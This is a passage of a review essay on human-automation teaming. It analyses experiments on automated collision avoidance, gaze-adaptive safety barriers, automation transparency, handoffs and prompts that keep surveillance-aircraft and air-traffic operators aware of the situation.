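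Now give damage a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w. Collision Avoidance saves 0.25 units of damage and costs 0.12 units of time, so it has the higher score only if

0.25w > 0.12(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than about 0.32. Below that, Waypoint comes out ahead, although nothing about the missions has changed.

Even "equal" weights depend on the worst trial in the experiment, because the formula divides by the maximum. If one more participant had taken twice as much damage as anyone else, the average damage figures would have halved, to about 0.15 and 0.025, and the scores would have become 0.625 and 0.6275. That one mission would have removed almost all of Collision Avoidance's advantage, even if the participant had been using Waypoint. Researchers can avoid this by fixing both limits in advance, for example at the damage that would destroy the aircraft and the time at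 which it would run out of power.

### Predictability and the worst missions

Agbeyibor and colleagues measured predictability by the interquartile range of the scores, which is the spread of the middle half of the trials. Under low task load, the range was 0.083 with Waypoint and 0.069 with Collision Avoidance. Under high task load, it was 0.163 with Waypoint and 0.057 with Collision Avoidance, so scores in typical missions varied about a third as much when the automated pilot avoided the enemy ships.

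They argue that a small range guarantees a minimum quality even from the least skilled operator. The interquartile range cannot show this, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores. Suppose Collision Avoidance scores 0.615 in 80 of 100 missions, and in the other 20 the software fails and the score drops to 0.115. The interquartile range is then zero, which makes performance look perfectly predictable, but the average is 0.515, below Waypoint's 0.55.

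Agbeyibor and colleagues chose this measure because a few outliers distorted the variance. But some of the outliers in damage came from failures of the avoidance software, which a commander would want to know about. The average score in the worst tenth of missions would show how bad the failures were, and the share of missions with damage above a set limit would show how often they happened.

### What a failure costs, and who catches it

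The invented averages can also show how operators' ability to deal with failures affects the choice. Suppose that the 0.05 units of damage with Collision Avoidance do not include software failures. The software fails in a fraction f of missions, and each failure adds one full unit of damage unless the operator catches it by noticing the problem and steering away in time. If operators catch a fraction c of failures, the average loss of score at equal weights is

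½ × f × (1 − c)

Collision Avoidance started with an advantage of 0.065, which disappears when

f = 0.13 / (1 − c)

If operators catch 70 percent of failures instead of 40 percent, the software failure rate at which the advantage disappears roughly doubles, from about 22 percent to about 43 percent.

This formula uses a catch rate, so the Georgia Tech probe pass rates of 44.4 and 70.3 percent should not be put into it. The higher figure also comes from Waypoint, which has no avoidance software to fail. An analyst who knows how many enemy ships there are may not notice that the automated pilot has stopped avoiding them, or may notice too late for the aircraft to turn, while an analyst who has lost count may see at once that the aircraft is about to enter a ring.

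Other research gives no standard way to convert one rate into the other. Bakdash and others warn that interventions which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, based on the weak average correlation in their larger meta-analysis. A designer who raised the pass rate from 44 to 70 percent could not assume that operators would catch more failures.

Measuring the catch rate directly requires many failures. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 40 percent from one of 70 percent, researchers would need to observe about 42 independent failures in each condition. If the software failed in one mission out of five, that would take 210 missions per condition. Researchers could make the software fail more often, but participants would then learn to watch for failures and would probably catch more of them than operators of a reliable system would.

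In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a fuller calculation of this kind to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the probability of a failure, how often each would miss failures or raise false alarms, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

False alarms matter for the surveillance aircraft because an analyst who distrusts the automated pilot may override it when nothing is wrong. If this happens in half of all missions and each needless override adds 0.05 units of time, the average score falls by 0.0125, which reduces the advantage of Collision Avoidance to 0.0525. An analyst who catches 70 percent of failures can then tolerate a failure rate of 35 percent, down from 43 percent.

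Staying aware can also take time away from classifying ships. Raising the catch rate from 40 to 70 percent prevents 0.3f units of damage per mission, or 0.03 units if the software fails in 10 percent of missions. At equal weights, that is worth 0.03 units of time, about 4 percent of the duration of a Collision Avoidance mission. If the extra monitoring lengthened missions by more than that, it would lower the average score. A commander who gave damage more weight would accept a longer delay.

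### Safety margins that follow the operator's gaze

The Georgia Tech group next tried to get the safety of control barrier functions without the delay. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) note that these functions lengthened missions by up to 20 percent in the 2024 experiment. They therefore designed a barrier that lets the aircraft fly faster and closer to enemy rings while the analyst is looking at the operator display.

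In the standard barrier, γ, which sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its safety margin, stays at a fixed value γ₀ (0.1 in this experiment). In the new version, called Adaptive Collision Avoidance, γ changes during the flight:

rate of change of γ = 5γ₀a

Here a is 1 while eye-tracking glasses show that the analyst is looking at the operator display, and −1 while the analyst is looking elsewhere. The software updates γ every 30 milliseconds and keeps it between γ₀ and 100γ₀. If the rate is per second, raising γ from its lowest value to its highest takes about 20 seconds of looking at the display. The adaptive barrier is as strict as the standard one if the analyst keeps looking away, and looser if the analyst looks at the display.

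In the earlier example, increasing γ a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 50 per minute, would make the software intervene about 60 metres outside the ring instead of 8 km, little more than a second before the aircraft entered. A real aircraft could not turn that quickly. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues assume that a permitted command always exists as γ varies, and leave the proof to future work.

They tested the barrier with 21 participants, five of whom had at least a private pilot's licence. Each participant flew with Waypoint, Collision Avoidance and Adaptive Collision Avoidance at both low task load (15 ships and a rectangular search pattern) and high task load (20 ships and a ladder pattern). Unlike in 2024, the ships did not move.

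| Behaviour | Mean duration | Compared with Waypoint | Damage | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 229.2 seconds | – | Common, especially under high task load | Highest |
| Collision Avoidance | 367.4 seconds | 60% longer | Almost none, apart from outliers | Lowest |
| Adaptive Collision Avoidance | 241.3 seconds | 5% longer | Almost none, apart from outliers | In between |

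Missions with Adaptive Collision Avoidance were significantly shorter than with the standard version (p < 0.001). They did not differ significantly from missions with Waypoint (p = 0.73), though this doesn't prove that the two take equally long. Participants had practised with Waypoint and standard Collision Avoidance but not with the adaptive version, so extra practice doesn't explain its shorter missions. Workload was higher with the adaptive version than with the standard one. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues suggest this is because a faster aircraft demands more vigilance, and they don't know whether the difference would disappear as operators got used to the adaptive version.

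These durations would change the result of the invented example. If Collision Avoidance makes missions 60 percent longer instead of 20 percent, its average time rises from 0.72 to 0.96 and its score falls to 0.495, below Waypoint's 0.55. Damage would then need a weight of at least 0.59 for Collision Avoidance to score higher than Waypoint. With a delay of only 5 percent and the same damage, the adaptive version would score 0.66, and it would score higher than Waypoint if damage had a weight above about 0.11.

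The result is good evidence that a looser barrier can save a lot of time in this simulator without much more damage. It is much weaker evidence that the barrier should depend on gaze, because the experiment did not include a fixed barrier with a larger γ. Participants who looked at the display for most of the mission would have had a loose barrier for most of it. The standard barrier may also have been unnecessarily strict, since it lengthened missions by three times the highest figure from 2024.

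A better test would add a condition in which the software set γ from another participant's gaze record. The barrier would then be equally loose on average, but its changes would not depend on where the current participant was looking. If missions were still as fast and as safe, tracking the operator's gaze would have contributed nothing.

A safety system can also intervene gradually without information about the operator's attention. The one that Singletary and colleagues tested on a modified F-16 blends the pilot's roll-rate and g-force commands with a backup controller's.

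The low damage also needs qualification. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues placed the ships far enough apart that the aircraft did not have to obey two barriers at once. This avoided the kind of failure that many moving ships had caused in 2024. The software still failed when a participant chose a new destination while the aircraft was flying at full speed at the edge of a ring. They expect operators would learn to be careful there. With moving ships, operators would also have to predict where the edge would be, which is harder when they are busy.

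### Gaze is not awareness

Jimenez Cortes and colleagues assume that an analyst looking at the operator display is attentive and has good situation awareness. They asked no probe questions, so the experiment cannot show whether this is true. The experiment tested the trade-off between speed and safety, but not how either version of Collision Avoidance affects awareness.

The group's 2024 results cast doubt on the assumption, because participants looked at the display more under high task load but did worse on the awareness question. If the adaptive barrier had been in use, it would have been loosest, on average, in the high-load trials, where participants did worst on that question.

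The signal may also be wrong at particular moments. After finding an enemy ship, participants had to report its identity and the size of its ring by radio. The radio panel does not count as part of the operator display, so a participant who looks at it while reporting a ring is classed as inattentive, and the barrier tightens. The barrier loosens when a participant looks at the score panel at the edge of the display, even if they have forgotten about the ring.

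*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road driving study, counted drivers as having looked at a brake light if their eyes rested on it for at least a tenth of a second. It separately classified drivers who looked at the light but did not respond as cases of inattentional blindness. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues' attention signal does not make this distinction.

Eye tracking alone also cannot determine why a person's gaze shifts, as Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) point out in *Attune*. They built a tool that replays these shifts to people who have been monitoring robots and asks them to explain each one. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI assistant that used readers' eye movements to guess when they needed help. Several participants reported that it mistook rereading or checking for confusion, and the researchers concluded that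 gaze is only a probabilistic cue to what a person understands.

A probabilistic cue may be good enough to decide when to offer a reader help, because an unnecessary offer does little harm. Using it to reduce a safety margin is riskier. If the software wrongly classifies an analyst as attentive, the aircraft may enter a ring before anyone reacts, whereas the opposite error makes the mission a little longer. The barrier should therefore require stronger evidence to loosen than to tighten. In Jimenez Cortes and colleagues' version, it loosens and tightens at the same rate.

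They propose replacing the two-valued signal with a richer measure that uses other bodily signals. Agbeyibor reports in the abstract of a doctoral thesis that a combination of such measures, including heart rate, breathing and eye tracking, can distinguish high workload from low. But no measure of workload shows how much an analyst knows. To find out whether any of these signals justifies a smaller margin, researchers would have to pause the simulation at high and low values of γ and ask analysts about the nearby rings. If analysts knew no more about the rings when γ was high, the software would be loosening the barrier without good reason.

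### Efficiency and awareness in remote operation

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared efficiency with awareness more directly. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task, either driving the robot or monitoring it as it drove itself. The operator decided when to switch between the two in one condition, and the robot decided in the other.

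When the robot decided, the task was more efficient and workload was lower, but operators felt less aware of the situation than when they decided themselves. Arie and colleagues call this a clear trade-off between operational efficiency and situational awareness.

The ratings measured perceived awareness, so they do not show that operators knew less. Self-ratings often rise as workload falls, but here they were lower in the condition with less workload, so that bias is unlikely to explain the result. Operators whose robot can take or return control at any moment may feel less aware because they feel less in charge. Probe questions about the robot's position and route would test whether they also knew less.

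Letting people decide when to switch may not always reduce efficiency either. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) compared human-initiated switching with mixed-initiative switching, in which the robot can also change the level of autonomy. The two performed equally well when the task was only navigation. Operators also seemed to improve with practice at both navigation and a secondary task, so any loss of efficiency may shrink with training. The equal performance does not contradict the result from the simulated office, where the robot made every switch, because operators can still switch levels themselves under mixed initiative.

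*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports that efficiency was 12.65 percent lower with high autonomy than with low autonomy, but it uses "efficiency" in a different sense, to mean the percentage of battery remaining in relation to flight time. The researchers observed medical delivery drones in upstate New York on 16 low-autonomy flights, during which the pilot could see the drone, and three high-autonomy flights, during which the drone flew out of sight. The same two pilots flew all 19 flights.

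The battery percentage remaining per minute of flight can fall merely because a flight is longer. A drone that always uses 2 percent of its battery per minute has 90 percent left after 5 minutes, or 18 percent per minute of flight. After 20 minutes it has 60 percent left, or 3 percent per minute. In the study, the drones used 9 percent less power per unit of flight time with high autonomy, and the researchers write in their discussion that the data suggested greater efficiency. But the high-autonomy flights followed straight lines, while the others flew large loops in stronger wind.

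The study found no sign that more autonomy lowered awareness. Two qualified drone pilots watched the operators and rated how well they monitored the drone's altitude, on a scale from unsatisfactory to highly effective. They gave the top rating on all three high-autonomy flights, slightly above the average for the low-autonomy flights. But it is easier to observe whether an operator is checking the altitude than whether the operator understands it, and with only three high-autonomy flights, the study could have missed even a large fall in awareness.

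## Designs tested to keep operators aware while automation navigates

Designers have tried several ways to keep operators aware without giving navigation back to them. A display can show what the automation is doing and why. The automation can wait for the operator's consent. The system can also display questions about the situation or indicate where to look. Each design addresses a different possible cause of low awareness, so testing it also provides some evidence about that cause.

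| Design | What the operator gets | Explanation it would support if awareness improved |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information about the automation's plans and reasons | Operators lacked this information or had no time to work it out |
| Consent | A decision to make | People learn less by watching than by acting |
| Engagement questions | A reason to think about the situation | Operators had stopped following what they no longer needed to know |
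| Attention guidance | A cue about where to look | Operators were looking at the wrong things |

The evidence about why operators might lose awareness is indirect because a design can work for more than one reason. A request for consent gives the surveillance analyst a decision to make, but it also makes the analyst look at the map, so it could help even if the only problem was that the analyst had stopped looking. To explain why awareness might fall most under high task load, an experiment would also have to show that the design helps more when operators are busy. Most experiments on these designs used a single level of task load, so they could not test this.

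### Transparency and its three levels

In 2014, Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and adjusts its actions to reach a goal. The model divides the information an agent can give its operator into three levels. In the surveillance aircraft, they would look something like this.

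| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plans | "Flying to the next search point, passing west of the enemy ship" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its choices | "The gap to the east is too narrow" |
| 3 | Predicted results and how uncertain they are | "Will pass 1 km outside the ring if the ship holds its course" |

These levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe the display, not what the operator knows. An analyst who reads that the aircraft will pass 1 km outside a ring has not projected anything, so a probe question about how close the aircraft will come tests whether the analyst read the display. Having the answer is useful, but the analyst may be unable to work it out if the software fails and the prediction disappears.

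The Georgia Tech simulator marked a detour with a trail of green dots, which is Level 1 information. The display did not show whether the avoidance software had found a safe path, which is also Level 1 information and was probably the most important omission.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military, and eight used the SAT model. Results generally favoured transparency, which appeared to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals.

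The review somewhat supports the idea that operators lose awareness because automation shows them too little. However, results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers integrated the extra information into the main display. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarised each outcome as better, worse or unchanged, so the trend does not show how large the benefit was. They excluded technical reports, and if null results are more common in those than in journals, the trend looks stronger than it is.

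Transparency, or showing operators what the automation plans to do, can either save their attention or take more of it. Suppose the analyst needs to know the automated pilot's plan twice a minute. Working it out from the map takes 6 seconds each time, while reading it from a panel takes 2, so the panel reduces the total from 12 seconds a minute to 4. But if the panel keeps changing and the analyst looks at it eight times a minute, reading it takes 16 seconds, which is longer than using the map. Putting the plan on the map, where the analyst is already looking, should reduce the attention it takes.

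### An Army experiment with three displays

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a technical report of the kind the review excluded, found little benefit for awareness. Forty-five students monitored a simulated unmanned ground vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. They had no other task and could not control the vehicle.

Each student used one of three displays. The simplest showed the current state of four of the vehicle's resources, such as its battery and communications. The second also marked areas where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might affect the vehicle, and areas that might help it. The third added the expected state of the resources at the end of the route and showed which marked areas were uncertain.

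The students answered eight awareness questions 18 times each. Boyce and colleagues compared all three groups on four of these questions. Average scores were 78.2 percent with the simplest display, 78.4 percent with the middle one and 76.0 percent with the fullest. The groups differed when the four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question. Workload ratings did not differ significantly either.

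Scores differed much more on other questions. When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, students with the simplest display scored 31 percent, while those with the second and third displays scored 86 and 79 percent. But the simplest display did not show the hazards, so students using it had little chance of knowing the answer, and Boyce and colleagues reasonably left such questions out of the three-way comparison. The gap shows that people can report what is on a display, but it is not evidence that they understand the vehicle better.

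The predictions on the third display were unlikely to raise the scores, because none of the eight questions asked directly about the future. Students also seem to have made little use of them. When asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students in that group named the current status and none named the predicted status. With 15 people per group, the experiment would also usually have missed a difference smaller than about one standard deviation.

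The Georgia Tech group later used the SAT model in a surveillance experiment with several agents. Agbeyibor reports in the abstract of the 2025 dissertation that more transparency improved performance and team fluency. Since fluency covers trust and workload as well as awareness, this result does not show that participants knew more about the situation. People who can see what an agent is about to do may coordinate with it better without knowing more about the ships.

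### An Army study that recommends hiding the automation's reasoning

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report dated November 2025, presents the strongest challenge to transparency. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios to instructions they heard, kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced fuel between tanks.

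Software estimated the aviator's workload from what was happening in the four tasks. One task became a candidate for automation when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, or for return to the aviator when it fell below a lower one. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80 percent on most tasks.

The researchers varied the display and the type of handoff between aviator and software. The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave aviators some influence over how the software made its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches that indicated which tasks were automated. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the software made the change itself. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with each combination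 of display and handoff.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload (p = 0.002), that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection (p = 0.005), and that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension (p < 0.001). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for demanding Army flights, and transparent displays mainly for training or on request. However, the report's averages contradict part of this conclusion.

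| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (SAGAT) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was better with opaque displays, but projection was much better with transparent ones, averaging 0.63 against 0.29. The p value of 0.005 is for a combination of ten measures, including eye movements, self-ratings and the SAGAT scores. To interpret this result, Vogl and colleagues calculated the formula that best separated the two kinds of display. Opaque sessions scored higher on it, but Vogl and colleagues appear to have overlooked that projection has a negative weight in the formula, so a higher score goes with worse projection.

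The workload result has a similar problem. NASA-TLX ratings were practically the same with both displays (p = 0.77). Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly: how efficiently aviators multitasked and how well they responded to the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the sign of both scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. In the original units, both were better with transparent displays. The average warning-light score was about 67 with transparent displays and 65 with opaque ones.

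The labels in the table of averages, rather than the text, could be wrong, but swapping "opaque" and "transparent" would not resolve the contradiction, because comprehension would then be better with transparent displays. Vogl and colleagues would have to check the original data.

### What the Army study's questions measured

The large difference in projection is also doubtful evidence for transparency. In the sessions with opaque displays and forced handoffs, projection scores averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, figures that five perfect scores and 19 zeros would give. In the other three conditions the standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.24, so many aviators must have had partial scores. This suggests that the questions or the scoring differed between conditions. If so, a difference in difficulty could account for much of the gap, as in the Georgia Tech experiment.

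The example questions in the report also have little to do with navigation. For perception, aviators had to give the current state of the warning lights. For comprehension, they had to identify which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. For projection, they had to say how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which came every 30 seconds. An aviator could answer the projection question by keeping track of the experiment's schedule, without knowing what the automation would do next.

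If the averages are correct, much of the conflict with the 2022 review disappears, because transparency had no clear effect on rated workload and mixed effects on awareness. The lower comprehension with transparent displays remains (p = 0.006), although it came mainly from the sessions with forced handoffs. Comprehension may have been lower because the panel showed the reason for moving a task between the aviator and the automation, but not how the automation was doing the task. For example, an aviator would still have had to look at the radio to know which frequency the automation had chosen.

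The panel was also separate from the four tasks and competed with them for attention, which may have left less time to notice which tasks had been reassigned. If so, the result supports the premise that attention is limited, and extra information would help a busy analyst only if it replaced a slower search. The result would not justify hiding the automated pilot's planned route, because the analyst already wants to know where the pilot is going.

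### Voluntary and forced handoffs

Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. These averages agree with Vogl and colleagues' conclusion on this point. The difference fits the explanation that people learn more by acting than by watching, since an aviator who chose to hand over the fuel task should more easily remember that it was automated. The high awareness scores that Agbeyibor and colleagues found with Search Optimization under high task load also fit this explanation.

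But the comprehension question may have been easier in the voluntary sessions. Automation did the work for an average of 15 percent of the time with opaque displays (standard deviation 28 percentage points) and 9 percent with transparent ones (standard deviation 20). This wide spread suggests that a few aviators used the automation heavily while many hardly used it. Those who rejected every suggestion could answer "none" without following anything. The researchers could rule this out by comparing aviators who experienced the same number of handoffs.

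Perception scores, however, were lower with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones, averaging 0.56 against 0.64 (p = 0.020), perhaps because considering the suggestions took attention away from the lights. Rated workload did not differ significantly, and radio task scores were much higher with voluntary handoffs, at 69 against 44.

When handoffs were voluntary, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated (p = 0.049). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation was designed to score only about 80 percent. People who consent to a handoff may still not check the automation afterwards.

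For navigation, it therefore matters whether the operator consents once or approves each detour. An analyst who switches on threat avoidance at the start of a mission has made a voluntary handoff, but may make no further decisions about enemy rings. Approving each detour would keep the analyst involved throughout, but the aircraft would keep flying towards the ring until a busy analyst responded. Vogl and colleagues accept forced handoffs in emergencies such as collision avoidance, provided the system explains the change and lets the crew take control back quickly.

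An experiment could separate the effect of deciding from the effect of being prompted. One group would approve or reject each detour, while another would see the same detours at the same moments and press a button only to acknowledge them. If both groups knew equally well where the rings were going, the prompt alone would explain the benefit. If the group that decided knew more, that would support the explanation based on acting and watching.

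### Questions that keep operators engaged

Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, used probe questions as cues to keep operators engaged. At Delft University of Technology, eight staff members and students supervised a simulated, fully automated air traffic control system. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared in a window beside the radar screen and stayed open for 30 seconds. The window also showed the participant's number of correct answers.

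Each participant worked with two sets of questions. The low-level set tested perception and comprehension, with questions such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. The high-level set tested comprehension and projection, with questions such as whether a conflict between two aircraft would become critical in a given number of minutes. After either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, the automation failed, an alarm sounded and the participant had to direct the traffic by hand.

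Participants rated their workload every two minutes. At the first rating after the failure, they rated it lower if they had been answering high-level questions (p = 0.035). The workload gap between supervising and manual control also seemed smallest when high-level questions preceded a late failure. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions were most useful during long periods of supervision. This is plausible because people who have already considered which aircraft are on conflicting routes have less to work out when they take over.

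However, the experiment had no condition without questions, so it cannot show whether the high-level questions helped or the low-level ones made things worse by drawing attention to unimportant details. The evidence for the lower workload peak is also weak. There were two ratings after the failure, and if the questions had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would be about a 7 percent chance of at least one p value of 0.035 or lower.

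The lower workload peak does not by itself show that participants were more aware. Some of the high-level questions were unclear to participants, who guessed, so Kim and colleagues did not consider the number of correct answers a good measure of what participants knew. The type of question also had no significant effect on manual control, as measured by the number of commands participants gave, how close aircraft came to each other, and how long collision alerts lasted. No aircraft came closer to another than the required minimum in any condition.

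If the questions did help, it was probably because they gave participants a reason to think ahead. This would support the explanation that people stop following what they don't need to know, or the explanation that they process it passively. It would not support the overload explanation, because the participants had no other work.

Answering the questions would take a busy analyst's time away from other work. If each answer took 15 seconds, as in Dao and colleagues' study of airline pilots, a question every 100 seconds would use 15 percent of the analyst's time. The analyst might then know more about the rings but fall behind in classifying ships. Kim and colleagues doubt that their tool is suitable for operational use. They consider it distracting and point out that it neither explains the automation nor lets people practise manual control. They suggest using it in training instead.

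### Guiding a pilot's attention in flight

Attention guidance tries to change where the operator looks, whereas the gaze-dependent safety margins tested at Georgia Tech change how the aircraft flies. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (January 2026), Kyle Smith and Thomas Schnell tested an attention calibration system during live aerial combat manoeuvres. Autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, but their control was simulated. Participants monitored the autonomy while doing other combat tasks, with and without the calibration system.

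Overall task performance and trust rose with the system, and workload fell. The experiment took place in real flight, so it is more realistic than the desktop and simulator studies. But Smith and Schnell list no probe of awareness among their measures, which were eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. Despite the title, the results do not establish that pilots knew more about what the aircraft was doing.

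Performance could improve and workload could drop even if awareness fell. A pilot who relies on cues for when to check the autonomy may stop checking it at other times and give that attention to the combat tasks. This would work well until the aircraft did something wrong without triggering a cue. The rise in trust could be a problem for the same reason, unless the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

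If guidance improved both pilots' performance on the combat tasks and their detection of the autonomy's errors, they could not have been dividing their attention optimally before. This would count against overload as the whole explanation, because the same pilots would be doing more with the same capacity. It would not prove that they had been complacent, because the system may give them new information about when to look.

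To test this, researchers could introduce errors in the autonomy's flying, some with a cue from the guidance system and some without, and record how quickly pilots noticed them. In a simulator, they could also pause the task and ask pilots where the aircraft was about to go and why. If pilots noticed only the cued errors, the guidance would be working as an alarm and would leave them no better prepared for failures it missed.
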